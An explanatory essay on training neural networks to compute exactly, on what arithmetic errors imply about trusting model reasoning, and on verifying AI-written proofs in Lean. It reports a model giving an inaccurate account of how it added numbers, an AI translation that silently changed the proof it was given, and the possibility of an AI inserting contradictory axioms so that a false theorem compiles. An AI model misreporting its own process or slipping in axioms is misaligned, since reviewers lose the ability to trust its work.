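Unaided arithmetic remains useful for checking that choice, and an approximate answer is often enough. In the theatre example, the estimate 400 × 12 = 4,800 rules out 3,207, the result of the wrong expression. The estimate is too rough to reveal the error in 4,842, a miscopy of the correct result.

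## Learning rules that are provably correct on every input

A calculator is exact because someone programmed the rule into it, but a neural network has to learn the rule from data, and even a huge dataset may fit more than one rule.

### When random examples fit two rules

György and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for comparing a pair of $m$-bit numbers (binary numbers with $m$ digits). "At least" is true when the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and "greater than" is true only when it is greater. The rules differ only when the two numbers are equal, which happens in a fraction $2^{-m}$ of all pairs, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers. A million random examples have about a 0.02% chance of including such a pair, and without one, both rules fit the data equally well.

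The same reasoning gives a lower bound for any two rules. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that they give different answers to a random question. The probability that $n$ random examples all fail to separate them is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at least $1-n\varepsilon$. This is more than one half whenever

$$n < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

When no example separates the two rules, the learner receives the same data whichever rule is correct, so its conclusion is wrong for at least one of them. With so few examples, every learner has at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing on one of the two rules. For 32-bit comparison, the bound is about 2.1 billion examples. A low average error takes far fewer examples, since the number needed to bring the error rate below $1/d$ for a linear rule on $d$-bit inputs grows only roughly as $d^2$.

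This bound does not show which of the two rules the learner fails on. A program that always applies "at least" needs no data if "at least" is correct. György and colleagues therefore proved a second bound, which applies to a single rule if the learner has certain symmetries. An ordinary multilayer network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike, and the answers yes and no alike. Swapping the two numbers in each example of "at least" and reversing each answer produces examples of "greater than". The network is therefore as likely to fail on one rule as on the other, and with fewer than $2^{m-1}$ random examples it has at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing on each.

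A similar bound holds for transformers. A transformer distinguishes positions, but before training, it treats the tokens 0 and 1 alike, and swapping all the 0s and 1s reverses the order of any two numbers. The bound does not apply directly to a pretrained language model, which has already learned to treat 0 and 1 differently.

A learner can need far fewer examples when they are well chosen than when they are random. György and colleagues considered a maximum-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the flat boundary farthest from the nearest examples. It can learn any linear rule on $d$ bits from $2d+2$ well-chosen examples. Both comparison rules are linear, so 130 examples could teach it either rule for two 32-bit numbers, where $d = 64$. But whoever chooses the examples has to know both the rule and the type of learner, and more powerful learners need larger sets.

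Training can also destroy exactness. György and colleagues cite a transformer that solved a logic task exactly with its starting weights but became inexact after further training on examples of the same task.

### The case for exact learning

Developers usually improve a general-purpose model by finding questions it gets wrong, adding similar data and retraining it. György and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't match what developers want, because nobody knows in advance which questions people will ask. Formal systems show that flawless deduction is possible, and designers of a system that is always right wouldn't have to decide which failures are acceptable.

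One objection is that existing methods are working and may eventually remove all the mistakes that matter. György and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that even a rare mistake may be catastrophic as people give AI systems more power to act. That depends on how the system is used, since a rare error in a shopping list does little harm.

Another objection is that nobody could verify exactness. Even to check that a network correctly compares two $m$-bit numbers, a tester might have to try all $2^{2m}$ inputs. György and colleagues answer that a training method can produce an exact network whether or not anyone can confirm it, and that some designs may be easier to verify than others.

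A third proposal is to have a learned model translate each question into symbols and leave the deduction to ordinary software. The translation then has to be flawless. A 2025 system reportedly translated mathematical statements correctly 76% of the time on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material. Newer models are much stronger, but Sketchpad's errors on word problems in 2026 also came from translation.

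### What input-output pairs cannot identify

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner with unlimited data. The learner sees input-output pairs of an unknown function one at a time, with every possible input eventually appearing, and guesses a program after each pair. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps to one correct program. Gold proved that no single learning algorithm succeeds for every function that a computer can calculate on all inputs.

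The reason is that someone who knows the learner can construct a computable function that it mispredicts infinitely often. The function starts with a run of 0s. Because the function that continues with 0 forever is computable, the learner must at some point predict that the next output is 0. The constructed function outputs 1 there, then returns to 0s until the learner predicts 0 again, and repeats this pattern forever. It is computable because running the learner shows when to insert each 1.

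Addition is learnable despite Gold's theorem. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, proved that a learner can identify every function computable in polynomial time, a class that includes addition and multiplication. The learner can go through a list of all programs with suitable time limits and always choose the first one that fits the data so far. Each wrong program eventually contradicts the data, so the learner reaches a correct one after finitely many changes. However, it cannot tell when it has done so, and the search would take far too long in practice.

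Papazov and Flammarion also proved that a learner can identify any computable function if it receives the visible steps of the computation as well as the result. They compare the learner to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard but can't see the teacher's thoughts.

### Programs that call themselves

Neural networks proven correct on every input date back to 2017. They build on the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015. It is a recurrent network, so it works step by step and carries an internal memory from one step to the next. At each step, it either calls a subprogram with arguments it selects or returns from the current subprogram. It is trained on traces that record every call and return.

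Cai, Shin and Song added recursion, which lets a subprogram call itself. An addition program, for example, can handle one column and then call itself for the rest. Each call starts with a fresh memory, so the network's choices depend only on the few symbols and arguments in that call. When only finitely many combinations of these can occur, a tester can check them all, and induction extends the result to inputs of any length. According to Papazov and colleagues, this method gave proofs for addition and several sorting algorithms, and the experiments reached 5,000-digit sums. The drawback is that someone has to divide the algorithm into subprograms and label every call and return.

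### Guarantees for learning instructions

The proofs for recursive programs apply to a network that has already been trained. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, before any training, that training on an algorithm's own instructions will produce exact results with high probability.

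The method stores the state of a calculation as a row of bits divided into small blocks. In binary addition, some blocks hold the digits of the two numbers and others hold carries. Each training example fills one block with one of its possible values, leaves the other blocks empty, and gives the change that should follow. To add two numbers, the trained network processes all the blocks at once, rounds its outputs to 0s and 1s, and repeats. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes at most 20 rounds. The network needs only 40 training examples, although there are about a million pairs of 10-bit numbers.

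The main difficulty is interference between examples, because several blocks are active at once during a calculation but only one was active in each example. For each output bit, the trained network in effect adds up the training answers. Examples that match the current state have a positive weight $w_1$, and the others have a weight $w_0$ that is zero or negative. Suppose the correct bit is 1 and $u$ non-matching examples also have a 1 there. The total is then

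$$w_1 + u\,w_0,$$

which stays positive as long as $u$ is less than $-w_1/w_0$. In binary addition, this ratio is at least 4 and $u$ is at most 1, so the sign of the total always gives the correct bit. Back de Luca and colleagues proved similar results for multiplication and for an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", from which a programmer can build any program.

The formula describes the average result of training networks with infinitely many hidden units. A single network deviates randomly from this average, so the method averages many networks. The number needed grows with the square of the number of bits. Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks with 50,000 hidden units on the simpler task of rearranging bits, and checked addition and multiplication by evaluating the formula. The memory size is also fixed, so longer numbers require a larger network and new training.

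*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), by Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, extends the guarantee to graphs, which are sets of connected nodes. Every node runs the same small learned program and exchanges messages with its neighbours, so the number of instructions grows at most logarithmically with the number of nodes. A single network that reads the whole graph needs many more. The guarantee covers breadth-first and depth-first search, which visit nodes in a systematic order, and the Bellman-Ford method for finding shortest paths. It again assumes infinite width, and it limits the number of neighbours per node and, for some algorithms, the total number of nodes.

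In both cases, the training data contain the whole algorithm, one instruction at a time. The contribution is a proof that a network trained by gradient descent stores these instructions precisely enough to combine them without error.

### Learning from visible actions on a grid

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026) removes the limit on memory by giving the network an external workspace, an unbounded grid in which each cell holds a digit, a sign such as +, or a blank. A small network, the controller, occupies one cell at a time. At each step it reads the symbol there, writes a symbol in its place, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops.

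Papazov and colleagues first wrote an expert machine for each task, with 11 internal states for binary addition and 108 for decimal multiplication. They ran each expert on short problems and recorded the symbol it read, the symbol it wrote and its move at every step. These traces leave out the expert's state, so the controller has to learn what to remember from earlier steps in order to choose the right action. For example, the addition expert leaves a 1 in place while it scans the first number, but erases a 1 when it picks up a digit from the second number to add it.

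The controller's memory is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. If $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, then

$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{write scores} = B_{x_t} h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{move scores} = C_{x_t} h_{t-1}.$$

Each symbol has its own matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. Training adjusts these matrices and the starting vector so that the controller predicts the expert's next action. The controller chooses the highest-scoring symbol and move. With a vector of $d$ numbers, it can represent any machine with $d$ states. The entry for the current state is 1, the others are 0, and the matrices move the 1.

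The researchers trained nine controllers per task with different training schedules. The last column of the table shows how many passed the hardest test.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Parameters | Length of test numbers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
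| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a controller had to match every expert action on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s takes 50,070,010 actions. All nine controllers for binary addition passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits.

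Two standard types of recurrent network also passed both binary tests, so the results don't depend on this particular controller. Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller with 4,335 parameters to run other machines, whose instructions it reads from the grid. After training on 75 traces of five programs with inputs of up to five symbols, it correctly ran those programs and five new ones on the test inputs of 500 symbols.

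### From the network to a proof

A proof has to cover every length, and the trained controller is too complicated to analyse directly. Even a vector of eleven 32-bit numbers has up to $2^{352}$ possible values. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a small machine from each controller:

1. They ran the controller on sample problems and recorded its vector at every step.
2. They grouped vectors that lay within a small distance of each other and treated each group as one state.
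3. If a group led to several groups after the same symbol, they merged those groups.
4. If a group produced different actions for the same symbol, they halved the distance and started again.
5. They merged states that behaved identically.

For binary addition, 100 runs gave a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert. For decimal multiplication, 2,000 runs gave one with 182 states.

In a second version of the controller, the matrices contain probabilities. Additional training pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and choosing the most probable next state and action gives a machine directly. This version learned binary arithmetic but could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

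The proofs divide the expert's work into phases and match each phase to one or more states of the extracted machine. In binary addition, the expert adds the digits of the second number to the first, one at a time from the right. If the first number is $A$ and the second has digits $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ from the right, then after $k$ digits the running total is

$$A + \sum_{j<k} b_j 2^j .$$

For 101 + 11 (5 + 3 in decimal), the total changes from 101 to 110 and then to 1000. Facts like this about the layout of the grid determine which symbols can occur in each phase. The remaining step is to check that the two machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching phases in every possible case, which takes 50 checks for binary addition and 1,509 for decimal multiplication. By induction, the machines behave identically on numbers of any length.

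GPT-6 Astra wrote eight proofs of this kind, and the researchers verified them. The proofs cover all four arithmetic tasks and the controller that runs other programs.

### Gaps between traces, tests and proofs

A controller can match the training traces without learning the right rule. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that takes the same actions as the expert on every binary sum whose first number has up to three digits. When it reaches a fourth digit, it stops without solving the sum. Training on all 196 pairs of binary numbers of up to three digits, including those with leading zeros, would not reveal the fault. A 38-state machine for multiplication fails in the same way when the first number has six or more digits.

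Some of the trained controllers had enough capacity to learn the faulty addition rule. Five of six larger controllers of the probability type still passed at 5,000 digits. Gradient descent therefore seems to favour rules that keep working on longer inputs, but nobody has explained why or how reliably.

Testing can't guarantee correctness on every input in general either. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take any two grid machines and calculate a test length such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. For any program, we can build two machines that simulate it for as many steps as their input has symbols. They perform the same visible actions unless the program stops within that time, in which case they end with different ones. The machines therefore agree on every input exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that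 calculated a sufficient test length could then decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. A similar result holds for training lengths in the theory of C-RASP. Neither result rules out a proof about a particular machine.

The eight proofs apply to the extracted machines. They extend to the neural controllers only if no further run would change the extracted machine. For binary addition, the machine did not change after the fourth of 100 runs, but for decimal multiplication it kept changing until run 1,870 of 2,000. The evidence for this assumption is therefore much weaker in the hardest task.

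For the probability version, the researchers assume that the vector always stays close to one that marks a single state. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation, $\rho$ the largest rounding error in a score, and $\mu$ the smallest lead of the right action, the controller is exact when

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho .$$

After the additional training, the relevant probabilities were within about $10^{-7}$ of 0 or 1. This doesn't prove that the deviation stays small over an unlimited number of steps. Anyone who needs the guarantee can avoid both assumptions by running the extracted machine instead of the network.

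### How much the traces give away

The expert's traces record where it moves, which digit it picks up and what it writes after each addition, so a single short sum provides many examples of correct decisions. The Neural GPU, which learned only from questions and answers, needed about 200,000 examples for binary addition, compared with 25 traces here. The expert must also exist beforehand, so the controller reconstructs a known procedure rather than discovering how to add.

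The controller still has to learn how to keep track of its place in the procedure. An earlier version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), argues that showing the network the machine's state transitions, as it says Hou and colleagues did, would make the task trivial because the network could memorise them. Training also doesn't require specifying how many states the expert has. For binary addition, the controller succeeded at 5,000 digits with vectors of 8, 11, 14 or 17 numbers and failed only with a vector of 5.

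Arithmetic may be an unusually favourable case. Papazov and Flammarion proved that no algorithm can learn every grid machine when both the number of traces and their length grow only polynomially with the number of states. The experts in these experiments are also slow. Their step count grows with the square of the input length, because they move each digit across the grid separately.

### Language models

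A language model's written steps resemble the expert's traces, since both show the work but not the internal state. But Papazov and colleagues did not test language models, and there are several obstacles to applying their method to them. The method needs a network that can track the state of any finite machine, which standard transformers cannot do in general. A language model also can't overwrite its text, so it would have trouble finding the latest value, as it does when simulating a Turing machine. Extraction has worked for controllers with at most 108 numbers in memory, far fewer than a language model uses. And for most questions in ordinary language, nobody can write an expert machine for the model to imitate.

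The closest evidence comes from György and colleagues, who trained a transformer to write out each deduction before answering a logic puzzle. It solved all the test puzzles of the type used in training and 99.9% of puzzles generated in a different way. Without written steps, it did much worse on both types.

A language model could also call an extracted machine as a tool, with the same benefits and limits as a calculator.

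## What arithmetic errors say about trusting a model's reasoning

A common argument starts from a wrong sum. If a language model can't add two long numbers, nobody should trust its reasoning about anything harder. Written out, the argument has four premises, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. The model makes mistakes on long sums.
2. It makes them because it has only heuristics and no general rule for addition.
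3. It reasons about other subjects in the same way.
4. Nobody can trust conclusions reached in this way.

### From wrong sums to a missing rule

Whether a model makes mistakes depends on the length of the sum and the conditions. In October 2026, three models that reasoned at length got every sum of up to 100 digits right, but all three made mistakes at 300 digits. Models still make arithmetic errors, though only on sums much longer than most people ever need.

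A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the rule or made a mistake while following it. Suppose one model follows the column method and gets one column in 20,000 wrong. Another uses a heuristic that works out each carry from only the next four columns to the right. Both get about 99.5% of random 100-digit sums right. On sums built around long carries, the first model still gets about 99.5% right, while the second gets at most about half right.

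Studies of model internals suggest that models use heuristics when they answer short sums in a single pass. It is unclear whether the newest models' errors on sums of 300 to 1,000 digits also come from heuristics, because nobody has sorted those errors by type.

### From addition to other reasoning

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly the evidence on AI reasoning seemed to reverse. Apple's researchers reported that reasoning models collapsed on simple puzzles, and soon afterwards such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

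Some weaknesses recur in different tasks, which gives some support to the view that arithmetic errors are a sign of a general flaw. Trouble copying repeated symbols, for example, affects text, puzzles and possibly long sums. Misaligned digits are therefore a reason to distrust a model with other long, repetitive material, such as a table of figures, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks that need no exact copying.

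Others compare these errors to human slips in mental arithmetic. A mathematician who drops a carry when multiplying in her head can still prove theorems, and she can do the multiplication correctly on paper. On this view, a single forward pass is like mental arithmetic, and written reasoning is like working on paper.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the same model takes a real intermediate step when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which lead to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model also has a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. So a model that adds this way can still reason step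 by step on other tasks, but the example doesn't show how often it does. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The comparison with people has limits too. A person can usually tell when a sum is too hard to do mentally, whereas models sometimes don't use a calculator when they need one. Some model errors are also systematic, like o4-mini's in Checkers Jumping, so asking the model again often produces the same mistake.

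### What the results of 2026 owe to tools and checking

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right when it could search the web and run code, and 46 when it could only run code.

The model could leave the arithmetic to its scripts in both conditions, so these scores don't measure how exactly it calculates on its own. They are better evidence against the third premise. In one problem, the model had to find equations for a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt them to four dimensions and solve them numerically without failing at the endpoints. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that a calculator would not have corrected.

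The test graded only final answers, but these were numbers that are hard to guess. Chandra and colleagues ran each model once. A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 9% on similar problems. Without web search, Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 43 problems that changed the theoretical conditions behind published physics results. Without tools, the models solved between 18.6% and 74.4% of the problems. Four of the five solved more with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments.

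The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, depended far more on search. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once, with access to code and a stored copy of the internet. Staff moved agents over from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents reached the result after about 88 hours and 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing and verifying a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

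Even at one error per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would contain 130,000 errors. Most would not matter, because the agents could abandon a failed attempt and only the final proof had to pass the check.

Search on this scale isn't always necessary. OpenAI also reports that a general-purpose reasoning model, without a surrounding system to guide it through proof strategies, disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, so here too the reason to accept it doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes.

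### Explanations given after the answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in that same conversation and found the same features for approximate size and last digit as when it was given only the sum, with no sign of the procedure it described.

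Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through whatever internal changes make its predictions more accurate.

The explanation still justifies the answer, because anyone can follow its steps and confirm that the sum is 95. But it is a misleading guide to the model's errors on other sums. A reader who believed it would expect errors from missed carries, but a poor estimate of the sum's size can make the answer wrong by 10 even when no carry is involved.

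### Mistakes planted in the working

Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, because the model takes them as input when it generates the rest. Researchers test whether the model relies on these steps by changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of worked solutions to grade-school word problems and asked them to finish. One version replaced the result of one equation with a wrong number, which lowered average accuracy from 96% to 78%. Another left out some of the steps and asked for the answer. The paper used 100 problems for each kind of change. The table shows five of the models.

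| Model | Accuracy with correct steps | Accuracy with one wrong result | Loss when steps were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 15 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | none |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | none |

In one problem, the planted error was 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27, so the written step determined its answer. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points when a step was wrong but none when steps were missing. It could evidently solve the problems without the supplied steps, but it usually followed them when they were wrong. It may still have needed written work, since a model could write the missing steps itself, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in one example.

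An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake or ignored the step. The rest of the reply sometimes shows which happened. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a planted 40 − 7 = 89 a typo and recalculated it as 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and reached the right answer, but never identified the wrong number.

Many of the planted errors were obvious, such as 9 × 4 = 15, so the scores may overstate how well models catch ordinary mistakes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses subtler errors, such as a reversed sign or a dropped term, placed at the start of the model's own reasoning.

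A model that can recover from a wrong step gives more reliable final answers, but its written steps can be a poorer record of how it reached them. Someone auditing the steps will find the real cause of a wrong answer if the model followed the wrong step, but an error that had no effect if the model corrected it without writing the correction down.

### What error-free tests allow

Testing can support trust without any account of how the model works. Suppose a model answers $n$ independent questions without an error. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

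$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in this bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred correct answers in a row are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to about 0.3%. No number of tests brings the bound to zero, which is why advocates of exact learning want a different kind of guarantee.

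For a task of $t$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $t$ times the average error rate per step, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep this risk below $\delta$, a tester who checks single steps needs

$$t \cdot \frac{3}{n} \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{3t}{\delta}.$$

To show that a 1,000-step task has at most a 5% risk of failure, a tester needs 60,000 single-step tests without an error. The tester could instead run the whole task 60 times, which also takes 60,000 steps. If every run succeeds, the bound on the failure rate is also 5% (3/60). Whole runs are better evidence because they can reveal mistakes that occur only late in a task or as a result of earlier ones.

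The bound covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test. If users ask certain kinds of question up to $K$ times as often as they appear in the test, the bound rises to $3K/n$. For example, a model that answers a thousand random sums without an error has a bound of 0.3%, but this rises to 30% for someone whose work involves long carries 100 times as often as the test. There is no bound for kinds of question that never appear in the test. The calculation also fails if developers correct the model's mistakes and then test it again on the same questions.

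### Moving trust from the model to the check

With a reliable checker, people can trust a proof without knowing how often the model is wrong. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that verifies proofs, checks every inference by the same fixed rules, whoever wrote it. If 1 attempt in 100 is correct, it takes a model 100 attempts on average to produce a valid proof, and the kernel rejects the others. Voting among the attempts can't replace the checker, because it works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one.

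An imperfect check gives less protection. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts. If it accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{q + (1-q)f}.$$

Suppose the check accepts 1 in every 1,000 wrong attempts. If 90% of attempts are right, about 0.01% of accepted answers are wrong. If only 1% are right, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong. Harder problems therefore need stricter checks, because fewer of the attempts are right.

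A check can also miss a particular kind of error. Casting out nines, an old test for sums, compares remainders after division by 9. Both 147 and 255 leave 3, so their sum must leave 6. The answer 302, which omits a carry, leaves 5, so the test rejects it. But shifting a number one place to the left doesn't change its remainder. The test therefore accepts 5,679,006 as the sum of 555,555 and 123,456, although this answer comes from misaligning the numbers so that 555,555 is one place too far left.

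Recomputing the answer independently catches more errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, several of Astra's answers at first seemed wrong because they disagreed with the experts' solutions. The disagreements showed the experts where to look for subtle errors in their own work, and Astra's answer was right each time. Agreement is weaker evidence if both sides misread the question or took the same faulty formula from a paper.

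Proof checking had its largest public test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no explanatory paper. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed it the next day.

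Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the proof met them:

- **Is the statement right?** The proof used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists had already examined.
- **Does all the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did, and the proof files they exported were identical. Each attempt took about 100 GB of memory.
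- **Does the code change a definition or add an axiom?** Reviewers restated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two tools confirmed that the proof established that statement.
- **Is the kernel itself sound?** Lean's official kernel has had bugs of this kind, so reviewers also ran the 61.6 GB proof file through independently written kernels.

The third question matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". An AI system could also place contradictory assumptions before a theorem. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the code would compile even if the theorem were false.

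### When the check proves something else

A checker confirms the formal statement it receives, just as a calculator evaluates the expression entered. October 2026 reports that Lean verification doesn't guarantee the correctness of AI-written proofs are based on *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a study of how AI systems translate mathematics into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish the claim that a theorem is true from the easily confused claim that the proof people read is correct.

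GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate into Lean a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. The theorem is true, but the proof Lean accepted was not the one the user had supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order $m$ using four further orders of derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. A bound on the effect of pressure also differs, and so does the argument for it. The researchers accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs the same review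 as any other because Lean has not checked it.

The problem is more serious when the translation changes the statement itself. Suppose $n$ is the smallest natural number for which $x + y = n$ has no solution in natural numbers. No such $n$ exists, because $x = n$ and $y = 0$ is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function defines $n$ as 0, and Lean accepts results that build on that definition.

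In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Meta's paper reported success on 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined that book could not find any that were translated accurately. The project had used mainly other AI systems to check whether its translations were faithful.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical text, whether its definitions make sense and so allow a faithful translation. This limit applies to translating texts in general, and people can still check a particular statement. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean, which specialists can read even if nobody reads the 17 million lines of proof. A library with thousands of new definitions needs far more human review, since a mistake in one definition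 can affect everything built on it.

These checks weaken the fourth premise wherever someone can state the question precisely and a program can verify the answer. Most questions in ordinary language don't meet those conditions. Before software can verify an insurance payout, someone has to decide what the policy's terms mean. A model that misreads those terms can still produce a calculation that passes every check.
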